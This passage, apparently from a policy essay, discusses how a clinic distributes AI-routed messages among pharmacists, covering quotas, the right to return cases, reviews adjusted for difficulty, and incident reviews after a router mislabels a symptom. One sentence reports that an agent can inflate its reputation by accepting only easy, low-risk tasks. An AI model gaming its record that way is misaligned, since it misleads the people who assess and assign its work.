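A cap based on a simple count also treats every message alike, but ten confusing messages may tire a pharmacist more than thirty plain ones. A better cap would give difficult cases more weight. The American rule on dispatcher numbers is a less precise version of this safeguard.

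### Returning a case without penalty

The right to return a case gives the handler some control over the assignment. It would help most with the patient who wrote that he takes the stairs slowly these days. A pharmacist who found that odd could send the message to his doctor without falling behind on her quota. The right wouldn't have helped with the message about faintness, because the pharmacist never saw the line that would have made her return it.

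If people can return cases without penalty, some will return every difficult one, leaving those cases to their colleagues. Cases may also be returned repeatedly. Tomašev and colleagues foresee tasks passing back and forth between recipients who are only just qualified, and they suggest waiting periods or rising fees for repeated transfers. Charging handlers a fee would restore the penalty that this right is supposed to remove. A clinic could instead assign any twice-returned message to a senior doctor, who must keep it.

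The returns would also help the owner find labeling errors before anyone collapses. If pharmacists keep sending back the same kind of message, the label is probably wrong for those messages.

People may not make much use of a formal right to refuse. Some nurses who could invoke safe harbor don't, and the drone operators seldom used their option to reject every action. A clinic can check whether its return button works by looking at who uses it late in the shift, when the pharmacists need it most.

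Tomašev and colleagues suggest that contracts should let the recipient of a task renegotiate after an unforeseen event. A similar provision would suit handlers. If one of two pharmacists fell ill, the other could renegotiate her quota that day instead of returning forty messages one at a time.

### Performance reviews that account for difficulty

Handlers who get the hardest cases tend to make the most mistakes, as in the example of the two reviewers. A fairer review compares how many errors each person made with how many an average colleague would have made on the same cases.

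Suppose average pharmacists make mistakes on 1% of plain messages and 10% of ambiguous ones. One pharmacist handles 900 plain messages and 100 ambiguous ones and makes 21 mistakes, compared with 19 for an average pharmacist. Another handles 1,000 plain messages and makes 12 mistakes, compared with an average of 10. The first makes almost twice as many mistakes as the second, but she is 11% above the average for the same messages, while the second is 20% above. With numbers this small, both differences could easily be chance, so they don't show that either pharmacist needs retraining.

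Supervisors learn more from this than from totals alone. But someone has to decide which messages were difficult, and the router's labels are a bad guide. The router filed the message about faintness as an ordinary refill request, so a review that relied on its labels would count the case as easy and make the pharmacist's mistake look worse. It would be safer for experienced staff to rate the difficulty of a sample of messages without knowing who handled them or what happened next.

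Adjusting fairly for case difficulty also removes a reason to avoid hard cases. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can improve its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, and people can do the same. They prefer separate records for different skills to a single score. They also suggest occasionally giving people work that a machine could have done, to keep their skills up. Reviewers shouldn't be marked down for struggling with hard cases they were given for practice.

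### Incident reviews that examine the allocation policy

After an accident, an organisation naturally starts with the person who made the last decision. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that this person often comes at the end of a chain, after someone else's objectives and constraints have shaped what she sees. If the organisation reviews only her part, it won't find out why the message reached her.

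According to an essay on AIhub, once people attribute a failure to "autonomous behavior", they tend to treat that as the final explanation. If the clinic's report attributed the failure only to the router acting autonomously, it would leave out the manager who set the quota and the vendor that trained the model.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight corrects single decisions before they do harm, as when a radiologist fixes an AI's report on one patient. Systemic oversight looks at many decisions together and can change the model, the task or the organisation. A third kind checks that everyone follows laws and contracts. Gaube and colleagues insist that organisations assign these jobs explicitly, and they warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. The pharmacist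 can do only real-time oversight, so finding out that the label hides symptoms is a task for someone who sees thousands of messages.

Staff reviewing an incident at the clinic would therefore have to examine the policy as well as the pharmacist's actions. They would need to find out how many other refill requests had mentioned a symptom, how often pharmacists missed those symptoms at different points in the shift, and what other quota or threshold the manager could have chosen. They could run last month's messages through the alternative settings and count how many would have gone to a doctor. This would give the manager the information he had needed before the accident, and after the first such review he could no longer claim that he had no way of knowing the policy's risks.

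One possible model is the Texas rule that requires nursing review committees to consider factors beyond a nurse's control. A clinic's rule could go further by requiring the router's owner to reply in writing to each finding within a month.

The person who chose the quota shouldn't lead the review, because he has an interest in finding that the pharmacist was careless. Reviewers also know that the case ended badly, which makes any policy look worse than it did at the time. They could reduce this bias by judging the policy on a random sample of cases, most of which turned out well. If the quota still looks reasonable and the pharmacist was not paying attention that afternoon, the reviewers should say so.
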